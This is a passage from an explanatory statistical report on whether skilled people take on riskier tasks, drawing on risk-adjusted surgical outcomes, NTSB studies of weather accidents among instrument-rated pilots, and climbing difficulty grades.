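| Low risk | 1% | 100 | 1.0 |
| Medium risk | 4% | 60 | 2.4 |
| High risk | 15% | 40 | 6.0 |
| All | | 200 | 9.4 |

If eight of the 200 patients die, the ratio is 8 / 9.4, or 0.85. The surgeon lost 15% fewer patients than an average surgeon would have lost with the same mix. If 2% of patients die in the reference population, the surgeon's raw death rate of 4% is twice the average, but the risk-adjusted rate is 0.85 × 2%, or 1.7%. Analysts who use a regression model instead of groups calculate the expected number of deaths by adding up the patients' individual probabilities of death.

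The expected death rate (9.4 / 200, or 4.7%) measures how risky the patients were, and the ratio estimates how well the surgeon did with them. The estimate is rough, because an average surgeon with these patients would have between about four and fifteen deaths 95% of the time.

Ratios can also mislead when two surgeons have very different patients. Suppose that A and B both lose 2% of low-risk patients and 8% of high-risk ones, while the reference rates are 1% and 10%. A operates on 90 low-risk patients and 10 high-risk ones, so we would expect 1.9 deaths at the reference rates and 2.6 at A's own, a ratio of 1.37. B operates on 20 low-risk patients and 80 high-risk ones, so we would expect 8.2 deaths at the reference rates and 6.8 at B's own, a ratio of 0.83. A looks much worse than B, although any given patient would be equally safe with either. This happens because the ratio compares each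 surgeon with an average surgeon who has the same patients, and most of A's patients are low-risk, the group in which both surgeons do worse than average.

### Patient risk over a heart surgeon's career

*Association Among Surgeon Experience, Patient Risk, and Outcomes in Coronary Artery Bypass* (Han, Bojko and colleagues, 2021) partly supports the premise that more experienced surgeons treat riskier patients. It covers 7,652 bypass operations, which route blood around blocked heart arteries, at a single centre between 2002 and 2018. Patients' median predicted risk of death was 1.35% for surgeons within about six years of finishing training and 1.55% for those in the next five years or so. It peaked at 1.78%, about a third above the starting level, for surgeons with 11.5 to 16.6 years' experience, then fell to 1.19% for the most experienced.

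Among the quarter of patients at highest risk, long-term survival improved with the surgeon's experience, while in the lowest-risk quarter it was similar regardless of experience. A hospital could therefore save more lives by giving its riskiest patients to experienced surgeons. This centre apparently gave them to its mid-career surgeons but not to its oldest, who may have chosen an easier workload.

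Weininger, Einarsson and colleagues (2021), in *The relationship between cardiac surgeon experience and average patient risk profile*, found no such pattern in 43,604 bypass operations by 336 surgeons in California and New York. Patients' expected mortality was similar however long the surgeon had practised, and so was the ratio of observed to expected deaths. They concluded that hospitals were not directing complex cases to more experienced surgeons. They also fitted flexible curves, which can show a rise followed by a fall that a straight line might miss. Because it covers surgeons from two whole states, this study is better evidence than Han's of what usually happens in bypass surgery.

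Experienced heart surgeons can still have harder work overall if they do more of the dangerous types of operation. Repairing or replacing a heart valve is about twice as likely to kill the patient as bypass surgery. Weininger, Mori and colleagues (2020), in *Association Between Cardiac Surgeons’ Number of Years in Practice and Surgical Outcomes*, found that surgeons in New York with less than ten years' practice had a median of 52 valve operations, against 127.5 for those with more. The difference was smaller for bypasses, with medians of 127.5 and 179.5. Risk-adjusted mortality for bypasses was 1.3% in both groups, but for valves it was 4.0% in the early-career group and 2.9% in the other. That difference could be due to chance, but mortality was also higher for early-career surgeons in a regression that adjusted for each surgeon's number of valve operations.

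In repeat heart surgery, where scar tissue from the first operation makes the second more dangerous, the newest surgeons had the riskiest patients. *Impact of Surgical Experience on Operative Mortality After Reoperative Cardiac Surgery* (2020) covers 2,314 patients and 34 surgeons over 33 years. Expected mortality was highest for surgeons in their first four years after training and low for those with 29 to 39 years' experience. The ratio of observed to expected deaths was 1.29 for the newest surgeons, 0.78 for those with 9 to 17 years' experience, and 1.53 for the oldest group, who lost more patients than expected despite having fairly easy cases. However, the researchers used the same data to set the career phases and to compare them, which tends to exaggerate the differences.

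Results of heart surgery on children born with heart defects follow a similar pattern late in surgeons' careers. In US data on 62,851 operations by 206 surgeons, the adjusted odds of death or a major complication were about the same for surgeons less than 15, 15 to 24 and 25 to 35 years out of medical school, but about 25% higher for those more than 35 years out. The researchers stressed that the youngest surgeons achieved their results under existing arrangements for referral and support. A junior surgeon who gets suitable cases and a senior colleague's help may do well even if they couldn't manage every case alone.

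In *Association between surgeon experience, level of supervision, and outcomes after hip fracture*, 11.5% of patients died when a resident operated unsupervised and 12.9% died when a senior doctor supervised. After adjustment, the risks were almost identical. Senior doctors probably let residents operate alone on fitter patients, which would lower the raw death rate for unsupervised operations.

Families can also influence who operates. *Assignment to More Senior Pediatric Cardiac Surgeons Following Socioeconomic Status* (2025) reports that better-off families were more likely to get a senior surgeon for their child. The data showed no difference in operative mortality between senior surgeons and their less senior colleagues. Where money or connections determine the assignment, a senior surgeon's patients may not be especially ill.

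Studies disagree on whether older surgeons have worse outcomes. *Association between surgeon age and postoperative complications/mortality*, a meta-analysis, found 14% higher mortality among patients of older surgeons than among patients of middle-aged ones, but results varied widely across the underlying studies. *Relation between surgeon age and postoperative outcomes* (2020) found that deaths, readmissions and complications fell almost linearly with surgeons' age, after adjustment for differences in patients, procedures and hospitals. HealthDay (2006) reported that Jennifer Waljee and colleagues had expected large differences between the youngest and oldest surgeons but found only small ones. In their study, age mattered mostly among surgeons who did few operations.

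Part of the disagreement may come from case mix. *Do older surgeons have safer hands?* cites research on thyroid surgery in which more experienced surgeons took more complicated cases, the opposite of Kelz's finding. Researchers can reduce the problem by rating surgeons' technique on video. They can also look at emergency operations, as a Harvard Medical School study of surgeons' age did, because emergency patients have little choice of surgeon.

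### Surgeons who take harder cases as they learn

Differences between young and old surgeons may reflect their generation or training as well as their experience. Researchers can avoid this problem by following the same surgeon over time, as they often do when a surgeon learns a new technique. Sng, Hara and colleagues (2013), in *The multiphasic learning curve for robot-assisted rectal surgery*, followed one surgeon through 197 operations with a surgical robot. He already had long experience of keyhole surgery, in which the surgeon works through small cuts with a camera.

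The first 35 operations formed a learning phase. In the next 93, operating times increased as the surgeon took more challenging cases, which could have suggested declining skill to anyone who saw only the times. Of the first 35 patients, 2.9% had received chemotherapy and radiotherapy, which can make surgery more difficult, compared with 32.7% of later patients. The share of tumours within seven centimetres of the anus, where the pelvis leaves little room to work, rose from 45.7% to 64.2%. The surgeon also had to free the upper bend of the bowel in 56.8% of later patients, up from 8.6%. Median blood loss stayed below 50 millilitres throughout, but patients in the later phases spent a day longer in hospital.

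*Challenges and Learning Curves in Adopting TaTME and Robotic Surgery* (Planellas, Cornejo and colleagues, 2022) describes an even clearer case at a Spanish hospital. Two surgeons learned to remove rectal tumours by working partly through the anus. Their average operating time fell from 250 minutes in the first 14 operations to 224 in the next 29, then rose to 268 in the last 24. The hospital had since acquired a robot and reserved the older technique for complex cases.

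By contrast, the share of patients with any complication fell from 68.4% in the first 19 operations to 20.8% in the remaining 48. None of the last 24 patients had a major complication or a leak where the surgeons had rejoined the bowel. The surgeons were doing harder operations more safely than they had once done easier ones. In terms of the earlier model, the difficulty of their work rose by less than their skill.

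*Hemorrhage in pheochromocytoma surgery* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2022) compared the first 125 and the last 126 operations that one team performed for a rare tumour of the adrenal gland. The median operating time fell from 145 to 120 minutes, while the share of patients with complications rose from 25.6% to 30.2%, a difference that could be due to chance. We would see this if the team had become more skilled and taken on more dangerous tumours. But the comparison covers only the outcomes, not the patients, so it's equally possible that the team became faster without becoming safer.

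The same caution applies to other learning curves that turn upwards. *Robotic cholecystectomy during surgical training*, a 2026 series of 441 gallbladder removals at a teaching hospital, found that operating times dropped below the average, then rose above it again after about the 50th procedure. Harder cases could explain the rise, but so could senior surgeons letting trainees do more of the operation.

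### Cumulative sum charts

Both studies of rectal surgery used a cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart to identify their phases. To draw one for operating times, an analyst subtracts the average time for the whole series from the time of each operation and keeps a running total of the differences. The line rises while the surgeon is slower than average and falls while the surgeon is faster.

Planellas and colleagues' chart of complications moves up by 0.343 for each patient without a complication and down by 0.657 for each patient with one, because the overall complication rate was 34.3%. Thirteen of the first 19 patients had complications, which took the line down to about −6.5. It climbed back to zero over the next 48 operations, in which ten patients had complications.

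A line drawn this way always ends at zero because it compares each case with the average of the same series. It can therefore show that a surgeon has improved, but not that the surgeon has become good. Even if complications came in random order, the line would have a highest and a lowest point, and an analyst who splits the series at either point will usually find some difference between the two parts. The chart also does not adjust for difficulty, so if a surgeon improves and takes harder cases at the same rate, the line will show no trend.

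Steiner, Cook and colleagues (2000) addressed the last problem in *Monitoring surgical performance using risk-adjusted cumulative sum charts*. Their chart uses each patient's predicted risk of death, p, to compare the hypothesis that the surgeon's patients die at the predicted odds with the hypothesis that the odds are higher by a chosen factor. If the factor is two, a death adds ln(2 / (1 + p)) to the running total and a survival subtracts ln(1 + p).

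| Predicted risk | Change if the patient dies | Change if the patient survives |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | +0.68 | −0.01 |
| 10% | +0.60 | −0.10 |
| 30% | +0.43 | −0.26 |
| 50% | +0.29 | −0.41 |

A death adds more to the surgeon's total if the patient was low-risk, and a survival subtracts more if the patient was high-risk. If the total would fall below zero, the analyst resets it to zero so that years of good results can't hide a later decline. A total above a preset limit signals that something may be wrong. A second chart, set up to detect lower odds of death, can show improvement.

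A simpler chart keeps a running total of expected minus actual deaths. Doctors find it easy to read, but Steiner and Woodall (2016), in *Debate*, used simulations to show that the risk-adjusted CUSUM performs much better for monitoring.

Some studies of robotic surgery have adjusted for risk. *Learning Curve for Robotic Colorectal Surgery*, a 2024 review, describes a series in which surgical failures, adjusted for risk, fell after 48 cases, levelled off, and fell again after 80. Operating time had stabilized after 40 cases, so it would have been a poor guide to when learning ended. In *Learning curves and outcomes of robotic colorectal surgery* (2026), the unadjusted and risk-adjusted curves for a single surgeon had much the same shape, which suggests that the recorded difficulty of the cases had little effect on the trend.

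Another version, the learning-curve CUSUM, assumes at first that a trainee is not yet competent and signals when the evidence shows otherwise. The original method doesn't adjust for risk when the outcome is a continuous measure such as operating time. *Risk-Adjusted learning curve assessment using comparative probability metrics* (2025) adapts it by setting a separate standard for each patient. For example, inadequate performance might mean a result twice as high as expected for a patient with those risk factors. Without this adjustment, a trainee who accepted harder cases early would seem to take longer to become competent.

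### Harder tumours in healthier patients

Describing difficulty with a single number, as this report has done so far and as the model of task choice did, can leave out a lot, as a series of kidney operations shows. *Purely Off-Clamp Sutureless Robotic Partial Nephrectomy for Novice Robotic Surgeons* (De Nunzio, Tema and colleagues, 2024) compared an expert who had done more than 300 robotic operations with a surgeon at another hospital who had never used a robot. Both removed kidney tumours without clamping the kidney's blood supply or stitching its wound.

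| | Novice (40 patients) | Expert (328 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Tumours in the most complex category | 0% | 23% |
| Tumours in the larger size class | 0% | 11% |
| Patients with severe general illness | 57% | 15% |

The expert operated on more complex tumours, but the novice's patients were in worse general health. The novice may have chosen simple tumours deliberately, which De Nunzio and colleagues consider reasonable for a beginner. Whose work was harder depends on the outcome being measured. A complex tumour makes it harder to remove all of the cancer and save the rest of the kidney, while a weak heart or lungs mainly make it harder for the patient to recover. An analyst who adjusted for only tumour complexity or only general health would be unfair to the surgeon whose cases were harder in the other respect.

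The researchers counted an operation as fully successful if it left no cancer at the edge of the cut, caused no serious complication and didn't reduce kidney function by 30% or more. The novice succeeded in 90% of cases and the expert in 93%. After the researchers matched the two groups on patient and tumour features, 23 patients of each surgeon remained, and the success rates were 87% for the novice and 100% for the expert. That difference of three patients could easily be due to chance, but a comparison this small also can't show that the surgeons were equally skilled. It also includes no tumours from the most complex category, because the novice had none to match, and any advantage the expert has may be greatest on those tumours.

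The novice was already highly skilled at the same kind of kidney operation by keyhole surgery. Years of experience with a particular tool can be a poor measure of skill at the whole task.

### What risk adjustment misses

Surgeons evidently see dangers in their patients that risk scores don't capture. *Factors which influence the cardiac surgeon's decision not to operate on patients* found that one heart unit did not operate on 12.8% of the patients referred to it, two thirds of them because surgeons thought the risk was too high. Many of those turned down had low scores on the EuroSCORE, a standard measure of risk in heart surgery.

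This kind of selection can make a surgeon look better than they are. Suppose a score gives 200 patients a 5% risk of death, but half really have a 2% risk and half an 8% risk. A surgeon who accepts everyone will lose about ten patients, for a ratio of 1. A second surgeon, no better at operating, recognizes the more dangerous half and declines them. That surgeon will lose about two of the remaining 100 patients, compared with a predicted five, for a ratio of 0.4. The lower ratio reflects good judgement about risk, and perhaps greater caution. Referral can have the opposite effect. If other doctors send a surgeon the patients who worry them for unrecorded reasons, the surgeon's ratio will be too high.

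Mid-career heart surgeons may therefore be better than their ratios suggest, if colleagues send them unusually difficult cases. The low expected mortality of the oldest surgeons in some of these studies could also be misleading, since it measures only recorded risk.

Hospitals also record the same facts differently. *Predicting hospital mortality among frequently readmitted patients* describes the "constant risk fallacy", the mistake of assuming that a risk factor has the same relationship to death in every hospital. It cites a British study in which the effects of patients' other illnesses and type of admission varied considerably between hospitals. Differences in coding and admission practice could explain this variation even if the quality of care were the same.

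For example, two hospitals might each treat 1,000 identical patients and lose 40 of them. The model predicts death rates of 3% for patients with no other illness on record and 6% for the rest. One hospital's clerks record another illness in 200 patients, which gives 36 expected deaths and a ratio of 1.11. The other hospital's more thorough clerks record one in 500 patients, which gives 45 expected deaths and a ratio of 0.89. Adjustment makes the second hospital look safer, although the raw death rates correctly showed no difference. Comparisons within a hospital, such as Kelz's, are less exposed to this problem, although individual surgeons may also differ in how fully they describe their patients.

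Risk adjustment is still better than no adjustment in many settings. *Statistical and Clinical Aspects of Hospital Outcomes Profiling* (2007) cites research on US veterans' hospitals which found that those with high risk-adjusted rates of death and complications also delivered surgical care differently. This is evidence that adjusted rates can identify hospitals with poorer care, but it doesn't show that they can rank individual surgeons, who each treat far fewer patients than a hospital does.

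### Avoidance of risky patients when results are public

New York began publishing hospitals' risk-adjusted death rates for heart surgery in 1990, and later published results for individual doctors. Doctors who expect the adjustment to be incomplete have a reason to refuse dangerous cases. HealthDay's *Some Doctors Avoid Heart Procedure for Risky Patients* covers a survey of New York doctors who perform angioplasty, in which a doctor widens a blocked heart artery with a balloon. A state health official acknowledged that 79% had indicated avoiding a procedure because of the risk, but described this as the kind of judgement doctors make every day. To tell defensive avoidance from good care, researchers would need to compare the outcomes of patients who were turned away with those of similar patients who had the procedure.

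Laurent Glance and colleagues checked whether surgeons avoided high-risk patients, using the records of 51,750 people who had bypass surgery in New York between 1997 and 1999. They measured each surgeon's quality by the ratio of observed to expected deaths, so their study tests the premise for skill, while the studies of career length test it only for experience. Riskier patients tended to have better surgeons. For every ten-point increase in a patient's predicted risk of death, the surgeon's ratio was 0.034 lower. According to *Cardiac surgeons are not reluctant to treat high-risk cardiac patients*, a summary from a US government health agency, the pattern also held within individual hospitals.

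The relationship was weak. A drop of 0.034 from a ratio of 1 would lower a patient's risk of death from 15% to about 14.5%. Part of the relationship may also be an artefact, since both sides of the comparison use the predicted risks. Healthcare Economist's *Are High-Quality Cardiac Surgeons Less Likely to Operate on High-Risk Patients* (2007) points out that some surgeons may label their patients as high-risk more readily than others, which would make their patients look sicker and their results look better than they are. The article also suggests that the best surgeons may be near the end of their careers and care less about scorecards, in which case the pattern might not last.

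Surgeons who took risky patients did not generally have worse published figures. In New York data from 1990 to 1992, covering 87 surgeons, risk-adjusted mortality was 2.94% for patients with a predicted risk of at least 7.5% and 3.02% for everyone else. But a single death can still substantially change the figures of a surgeon who does few operations. *The Relationship Between Cardiac Surgeon Experience and Patient Complexity*, an earlier version of the study of California and New York, gives a median of 103 bypasses per surgeon over the two or three years it covers. At a 2% expected death rate, that is about two expected deaths, so one more death raises the ratio of observed to expected deaths by about 0.5.

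Glance's finding is also consistent with surgeons avoiding some high-risk patients. If every surgeon declined the patients at highest risk, a database of operations would not include them, and the best surgeons could still have the riskiest of the patients who remained.

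## Accident flights compared with other flights in the same weather

Hospitals record patients who survive as well as those who die, but aviation investigators seldom know how many flights similar to those that crashed landed safely. This makes it hard to compare pilots' safety in bad weather, because some pilots fly in it far more often than others. To address this problem, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) looked for pilots who had flown safely near each accident at about the same time for its 2005 study, *Risk Factors Associated with Weather-Related General Aviation Accidents*.

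General aviation is mostly private and business flying in light aircraft. The study's definition excludes airlines, air taxis and air tours. According to the NTSB, weather-related accidents make up only 6% of general aviation accidents but cause more than a quarter of the deaths.

### What an instrument rating allows

A pilot in cloud can't see the horizon and has to control the aircraft by its instruments. An instrument rating is an additional qualification that permits this. Boyd and Scharf (2023), in *Deficient Aeronautical Decision-Making Contributions to Fatal General Aviation Accidents*, explain that rated pilots may fly without an outside view if they file an instrument flight plan. Without one, all pilots have to follow visual flight rules, which set minimums for visibility and cloud base height. Unrated private pilots have very little training for cloud. Turner, a flight instructor,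 says the requirement is three hours of simulated instrument flight.

Pilots with an instrument rating are more skilled at flying in poor visibility, but they are also allowed to fly in it. They may routinely fly in low cloud that would keep an unrated pilot on the ground. Some weather is dangerous for both groups, since most light aircraft aren't certified for icing conditions and thunderstorm air currents can break them up.

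### How NTSB chose the comparison flights

The NTSB collected data on 72 accidents that happened in cloud or poor visibility between August 2003 and April 2004, and on 135 flights that ended safely. Each comparison flight took place within 30 miles and 30 minutes of an accident, in similar weather, and had the same number and type of engines and the same flight rules (visual or instrument) as the accident flight.

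The investigators used flight-tracking software to find comparison flights on instrument plans. Visual flights were harder to trace, so the investigators contacted airports and aviation businesses within 30 miles of the accident and along the route. Every pilot they contacted agreed to take part, and most interviews took place within 72 hours of the accident.

This is a case-control study, a comparison of events that ended badly with similar events that did not. Accidents are so rare that investigators would have to follow an enormous number of flights to observe 72 of them. It takes much less work to start with the accidents, sample some safe flights, and compare how common a characteristic is in the two groups. The NTSB points out that investigators who study only accidents can mistake something common to most pilots for a cause of accidents.

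A case-control study usually produces an odds ratio. The odds of holding a rating are the share of pilots who hold one divided by the share who don't. The odds ratio is the odds in one group divided by the odds in the other, and for rare events it is close to the ratio of the risks. A case-control study can't show what share of flights crash, because the investigators decide how many safe flights to include.

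### Two comparison groups with opposite results

About 68% of the accident pilots held an instrument rating, compared with 51% of active pilots in the United States, according to Turner. The odds of holding the rating were 0.68 / 0.32 = 2.1 for the accident pilots and 0.51 / 0.49 = 1.04 for active pilots, so the odds ratio is about 2. In this comparison with all active pilots, the rating is associated with about twice the odds of a weather accident.

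The contrast is probably larger among private pilots, who do much of the recreational flying. Private pilots made up 61% of the accident group, and 36% of the group held commercial or airline licences. Even if everyone in that 36% had an instrument rating, at least 52% of the private pilots must have had one. *Fatal Accident Rates for Instrument-Rated Private Pilots* (Shao, Guindani and Boyd, 2014) reports that 28% of US private pilots held the rating in 2012. If the share was similar in 2003, the odds ratio for private pilots was nearly 3.

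Comparing accident pilots with other pilots who flew in the same weather gives the opposite result. In the study's regression, pilots without a rating had 4.8 times the odds of an accident as pilots with one (95% interval 1.8 to 12.8).

Both results can be true because the number of weather accidents per pilot depends on two things:

accidents per pilot = flights in bad weather per pilot × accidents per such flight

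If rated pilots have 2.0 times as many accidents per pilot as unrated pilots but 0.21 times as many per flight, they must make about ten times as many flights in bad weather. About 91% of the pilots flying in that weather would hold a rating, although only half of all pilots do. These figures are rough, because the regression adjusted for eight other factors and the comparison with all pilots adjusted for none. But even a much smaller difference in how often the two groups fly in bad weather could make the safer group look more dangerous.

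### The effect of matching on flight rules

Only pilots with an instrument rating may file an instrument flight plan. When the NTSB matched an accident flight on an instrument plan with safe flights on the same kind of plan, nearly all the pilots in both groups must have held the rating. These flights can't show whether the rating helps, so the evidence comes from flights under visual rules.

The table shows how this affects the estimate. The numbers of rated and unrated accident pilots are real, but the division by flight rules is invented, and the comparison pilots' ratings are chosen to give an overall odds ratio of 4.8.

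| Flight rules | Accident pilots | Comparison pilots | Odds ratio for having no rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instrument | 30 rated, 0 unrated | 60 rated, 0 unrated | Can't be calculated |
| Visual | 19 rated, 23 unrated | 63 rated, 12 unrated | 6.4 |
| All flights | 49 rated, 23 unrated | 123 rated, 12 unrated | 4.8 |

The odds ratio is 6.4 among visual flights, where the comparison is informative. Including instrument flights moves it closer to 1. The NTSB used an ordinary logistic regression, which pools all the flights instead of comparing each accident flight only with its matches, so its estimate may be too low.

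Matching on flight rules can also hide part of the benefit of an instrument rating, because the rating affects safety partly by changing which rules a pilot can fly under. A rated pilot can file an instrument plan and climb into the cloud with help from air traffic control, while an unrated pilot has to stay below it, closer to the hills. A pilot deciding whether to train for the rating would want to include this benefit, along with the risk from the extra bad-weather flights they would probably make afterwards.

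Other features of the study could make 4.8 too high. No comparison pilots refused to take part, but the investigators may have missed some who flew visually without a plan, especially from small airfields, and those pilots may have been less likely to hold a rating. In the invented example, replacing 12 rated comparison pilots with unrated ones would cut the overall odds ratio from 4.8 to 2.2. The regression also estimated about 16 coefficients from 72 accidents, and large odds ratios tend to be exaggerated with so little data. The study is good evidence that rated pilots were safer in the same weather, but it is weak evidence of the size of the difference.

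The NTSB's method of finding comparison pilots still has a clear advantage over an open call for volunteers. *Comparative Analysis of Accident and Non-Accident Pilots* (Ison, 2015) compared pilots in the NTSB accident database with 1,829 pilots recruited through aviation websites. Those volunteers may have been unusually keen or careful, and the study didn't match them with the accident pilots by weather.

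Even a perfectly matched study of this kind would reveal little about caution, because it includes only pilots who took off and doesn't count those in each group who saw the forecast and stayed at home. Researchers can observe such decisions directly in flight-simulator experiments.

### Flight hours and flying careers

The accident pilots averaged 1,300 flight hours and the comparison pilots 2,270. But when the NTSB sorted pilots into four bands, from under 500 hours to over 3,000, the difference between the groups was small enough to be due to chance. Flight hours didn't predict accidents in the regression either (p = 0.79). The two groups had also been pilots for a similar number of years.

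Experience may still help, because a study of 72 accidents could miss a moderate effect. The regression also held the instrument rating fixed, so it excluded any benefit that hours bring by helping pilots earn one. But total hours are probably a poor measure of skill in cloud, since a pilot can log thousands of them in clear weather. In its *Safety Recommendation* (2005), the NTSB cites a survey in which pilots' knowledge of weather was unrelated to their total hours once the researcher accounted for their level of training.

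A Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) analysis that used a different comparison group did find that pilots who crashed after flying visually into cloud had fewer flight hours than pilots in other general aviation accidents. Experience may help pilots avoid entering cloud by mistake but make little difference once they are flying in poor visibility.

The age at which pilots started predicted accidents better than their flight hours did. Those who first qualified after age 25 had 4.5 times the odds of an accident. The NTSB doubts that physical ageing was responsible, and suggests that people who start young are more likely to be training for a career. Pilots were being paid on 33% of the comparison flights, against 17% of the accident flights. The comparison pilots were also less likely to own the aircraft they flew (56% against 76%).

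Professional pilots have regular training and employers who can check their work or cancel a flight. Their better results may reflect their employers' caution as well as their own skill. Instrument-rated pilots' results may likewise reflect their attitude to flying as well as their training, if people who take flying seriously are more likely to earn the rating. The regression adjusted for whether a flight was paid and for the pilot's highest licence, but it had no measure of how carefully pilots had flown before they earned the rating.

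### Departures into forecast icing and thunderstorms

Boyd and Scharf examined 1,481 fatal accidents between 1991 and 2019 in which private pilots were flying single-engine aircraft on personal trips. In 195 of them, the pilot had taken off despite known or forecast bad weather. The type of weather differed sharply between rated and unrated pilots.

| Known or forecast weather | Share of unrated pilots' accidents | Share of rated pilots' accidents |
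|---|---|---|
| Visibility or cloud too low for visual flight | 92% | 49% |
| Icing | under 4% | 34% |
| Thunderstorms | 4% | 15% |

Boyd and Scharf describe rated pilots as over-represented in accidents involving icing and thunderstorms. Their percentages are shares of each group's accidents, so they don't show that rated pilots had more of these accidents per flight, or even per pilot. Suppose that unrated pilots have 100 accidents, of which 92 involve low visibility, four icing and four thunderstorms. If instrument training prevented 84 of the visibility accidents and none of the others, 16 accidents would remain. Icing and thunderstorms would still account for four each, but that would now be 25% of the total, about six times their original share.

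The training can't be the whole explanation, because icing accidents were roughly as common as thunderstorm accidents among unrated pilots but more than twice as common as thunderstorm accidents among rated ones. Greater exposure could account for the difference, since rated pilots spend more time in cloud, where ice usually forms on aircraft. The pattern continued after takeoff, with late or missing responses to icing accounting for 21% of rated pilots' fatal accidents from poor in-flight decisions and less than 1% of unrated pilots'.

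Pilots with an instrument rating may also be less cautious. Because they can handle cloud, they may start to treat an icing forecast as manageable too, even though the rating does nothing to keep ice off the wings. The accident reports cover only pilots who flew and died, so to distinguish less caution from greater exposure, researchers would need to know how often rated and unrated pilots cancelled when the forecast included ice.

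Nearly half of the instrument-rated pilots' visibility accidents happened after they set off under visual rules in weather that called for an instrument plan. Some may have been careless or in a hurry, but others may have known that their instrument skills were out of date.

Boyd and Scharf also compared pilots whose poor decisions had contributed to an accident with pilots whose accidents had unrelated causes, such as sudden equipment failure. The second group is a rough sample of the pilots who are flying. Median experience was 594 hours in the first group and 772 in the second, a difference that could be due to chance. So these data give little support to the idea that poor decisions come mainly from inexperienced pilots.

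### Flights in low cloud without recent practice

To fly on an instrument flight plan, US pilots must have made at least six instrument approaches (descents to a runway by instruments) in the previous six months. Boyd (2022), in *Instrument flying infrequency and weather decision-making for general aviation pilots*, used aircraft's broadcast positions to check how much practice pilots were getting. He tracked 1,684 flights in Texas between August 2020 and March 2021 by 106 aircraft, each with one owner, an instrument-rated private pilot.

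More than 80% of the owners had flown fewer approaches than required. Of those, 24%, or about 20 people, still took off into low cloud. Half flew more than 242 nautical miles, and the weather is more likely to change on a longer flight. In the NTSB study, flights planned for more than 300 nautical miles had 4.6 times the odds of an accident.

These owners still had the permission that comes with a rating, but some of their skill was probably fading. Taking off into cloud in that state suggests either low caution or overconfidence, which can produce the same behaviour in the model of task choice. But some of the owners may have been better prepared than they seemed, because aircraft tracking doesn't record practice in a simulator or someone else's plane, or whether an instructor was on board.

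The 24% also needs to be compared with the share of owners with recent practice who took off into low cloud during the same months. If most of them did, a lack of practice made owners more cautious. If the share was about the same in both groups, owners were ignoring their loss of practice.

### Airline and air ambulance pilots in bad weather

US airlines have about one accident per million flight hours, compared with about 60 in general aviation. *A Comparison of General Aviation Accidents Involving Airline Pilots* (2020) examined whether airline pilots remain safer in light aircraft by comparing their accidents in these aircraft with those of instrument-rated private pilots. In poor visibility, loss of control in flight caused 40% of the private pilots' fatal accidents and none of the airline pilots'. We would expect this difference if airline pilots were more skilled at flying on instruments.

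However, 7% of the airline pilots' accidents involved breaking a federal rule, compared with 3% of the private pilots'. Many of these airline pilots had skipped an official weather briefing or deliberately flown in cloud without an instrument flight plan. Airline pilots may take less care when no airline is supervising them. But these percentages are again shares of accidents, so the airline pilots' figure would also be higher if they had fewer accidents of other kinds.

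Airline pilots also had twice the share of accidents involving loss of directional control on the ground. The study attributes this to their preference for tail-wheel aircraft, which are harder to steer on a runway. This is a plausible case of skilled people choosing a harder task for pleasure and having more of one kind of accident as a result.

*Pilot decision making in weather-related night fatal helicopter emergency medical service accidents*, by Aherne, Zhang and colleagues, reports that air ambulance accidents at night under visual flight rules were over nine times as likely to be fatal when the pilot had less than six years' experience of air ambulance flying. This finding is about how severe the accidents were, so it doesn't show which pilots flew in the worst weather or how often they crashed.

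### Accidents per pilot and per hour

*Predicting Accident Rates From General Aviation Pilot Total Flight Hours* (Knecht, 2015) gives figures for pilots and flight hours but not weather. Its data cover serious and fatal accidents from January 2003 to August 2007 among pilots licensed after 1995.

| | Rated pilots | Unrated pilots |
|---|---|---|
| Number of pilots | 28,360 | 39,327 |
| Pilots with a serious or fatal accident | 2.9% | 2.6% |
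| Average hours flown per year | 275 | 67 |
| Accidents per 100,000 hours | 2.3 | 8.5 |

Rated pilots were slightly more likely to have an accident, but they flew about four times as much, so their accident rate per hour was 3.7 times lower. If they also flew in worse weather, as the NTSB figures suggest, their skill more than offset the added risk. But they averaged 275 hours a year, so many of them probably flew for a living. Any hours they spent flying airliners would make their accident rate in light aircraft look lower than it was.

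The FAA's *General Aviation and Part 135 Activity Surveys* break down hours flown in instrument conditions by type of aircraft, region and time of day, but not by the pilot's qualifications. Even if they did include qualifications, accident rates per hour in cloud would be hard to interpret. Pilots without an instrument rating can't legally fly in cloud alone, so most of their hours there would come from mistakes or broken rules, while rated pilots would mostly have planned theirs.

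To measure caution, researchers would need to observe what pilots do when they meet bad weather, whether or not they crash. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) did this in a study that compared pilots' different responses to bad weather instead of comparing accidents with safe flights. Researchers could also use Boyd's tracking method to study decisions on the ground, if they included unrated owners and counted the days each aircraft stayed parked.

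## Surveys and injury reports from rock climbers

Guidebooks and climbing gyms publish a difficulty grade for each route in advance, whereas researchers who study surgeons and pilots have to work out how hard a task was from medical records or weather reports. Novices and experts can also try the same route, which rarely happens with a patient or a flight. Climbing should therefore be a good place to test whether experienced people take on harder tasks until their risk returns to its original level. But most of the evidence comes from questionnaires, and few of them record all three of grades, falls and time spent climbing.

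### What a climbing grade measures

The first person to climb a route usually proposes a grade, which later climbers confirm or revise. Countries use different scales. Germany uses one from the International Climbing and Mountaineering Federation that has no upper limit, and its hardest route in 2018 was graded 12−, according to *Risks Seem Low While Climbing High* (Raue, Kolodziej and colleagues, 2018). American grades for roped climbs start at about 5.0, and from 5.10 upwards each number has four letter grades, from a to d.

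A grade mainly describes how hard the moves are, so it is a good measure of how hard it is to avoid falling but a poor measure of how hard it is to avoid injury. The harm from a fall depends on the height, the rock below and the protection, the points where the rope is attached to the rock. A lead climber clips the rope to protection on the way up while a partner holds the other end. A climber who falls drops twice the distance to the last clip, plus any slack and stretch in the rope. With bolts two metres apart, a climber who falls just before reaching the next bolt drops about four metres, or about eight if they skipped the previous one.

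*Analyzing Injury Patterns in Climbing* (Kovářová, Pyszko and Kikalová, 2024) explains that pieces of protection can be further apart outdoors than on indoor walls, and that the first is sometimes high above the ground. In traditional climbing, the leader places removable protection along the way. The gaps between pieces are especially long on Czech sandstone, where grades reflect historical development more than the routes' present state.

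A harder route can therefore be safer. Suppose a climber has a 50% chance of falling on a steep route with closely spaced bolts and nothing to hit, where one fall in 5,000 causes a serious injury. The risk of serious injury is 1 in 10,000 per attempt. On an easier route with ledges and little protection, the same climber has a 1% chance of falling, but one fall in 20 causes a serious injury. The risk is 1 in 2,000, five times as high. Some guidebooks warn about poor protection, but a survey that records only a climber's hardest grade contains no information about it.

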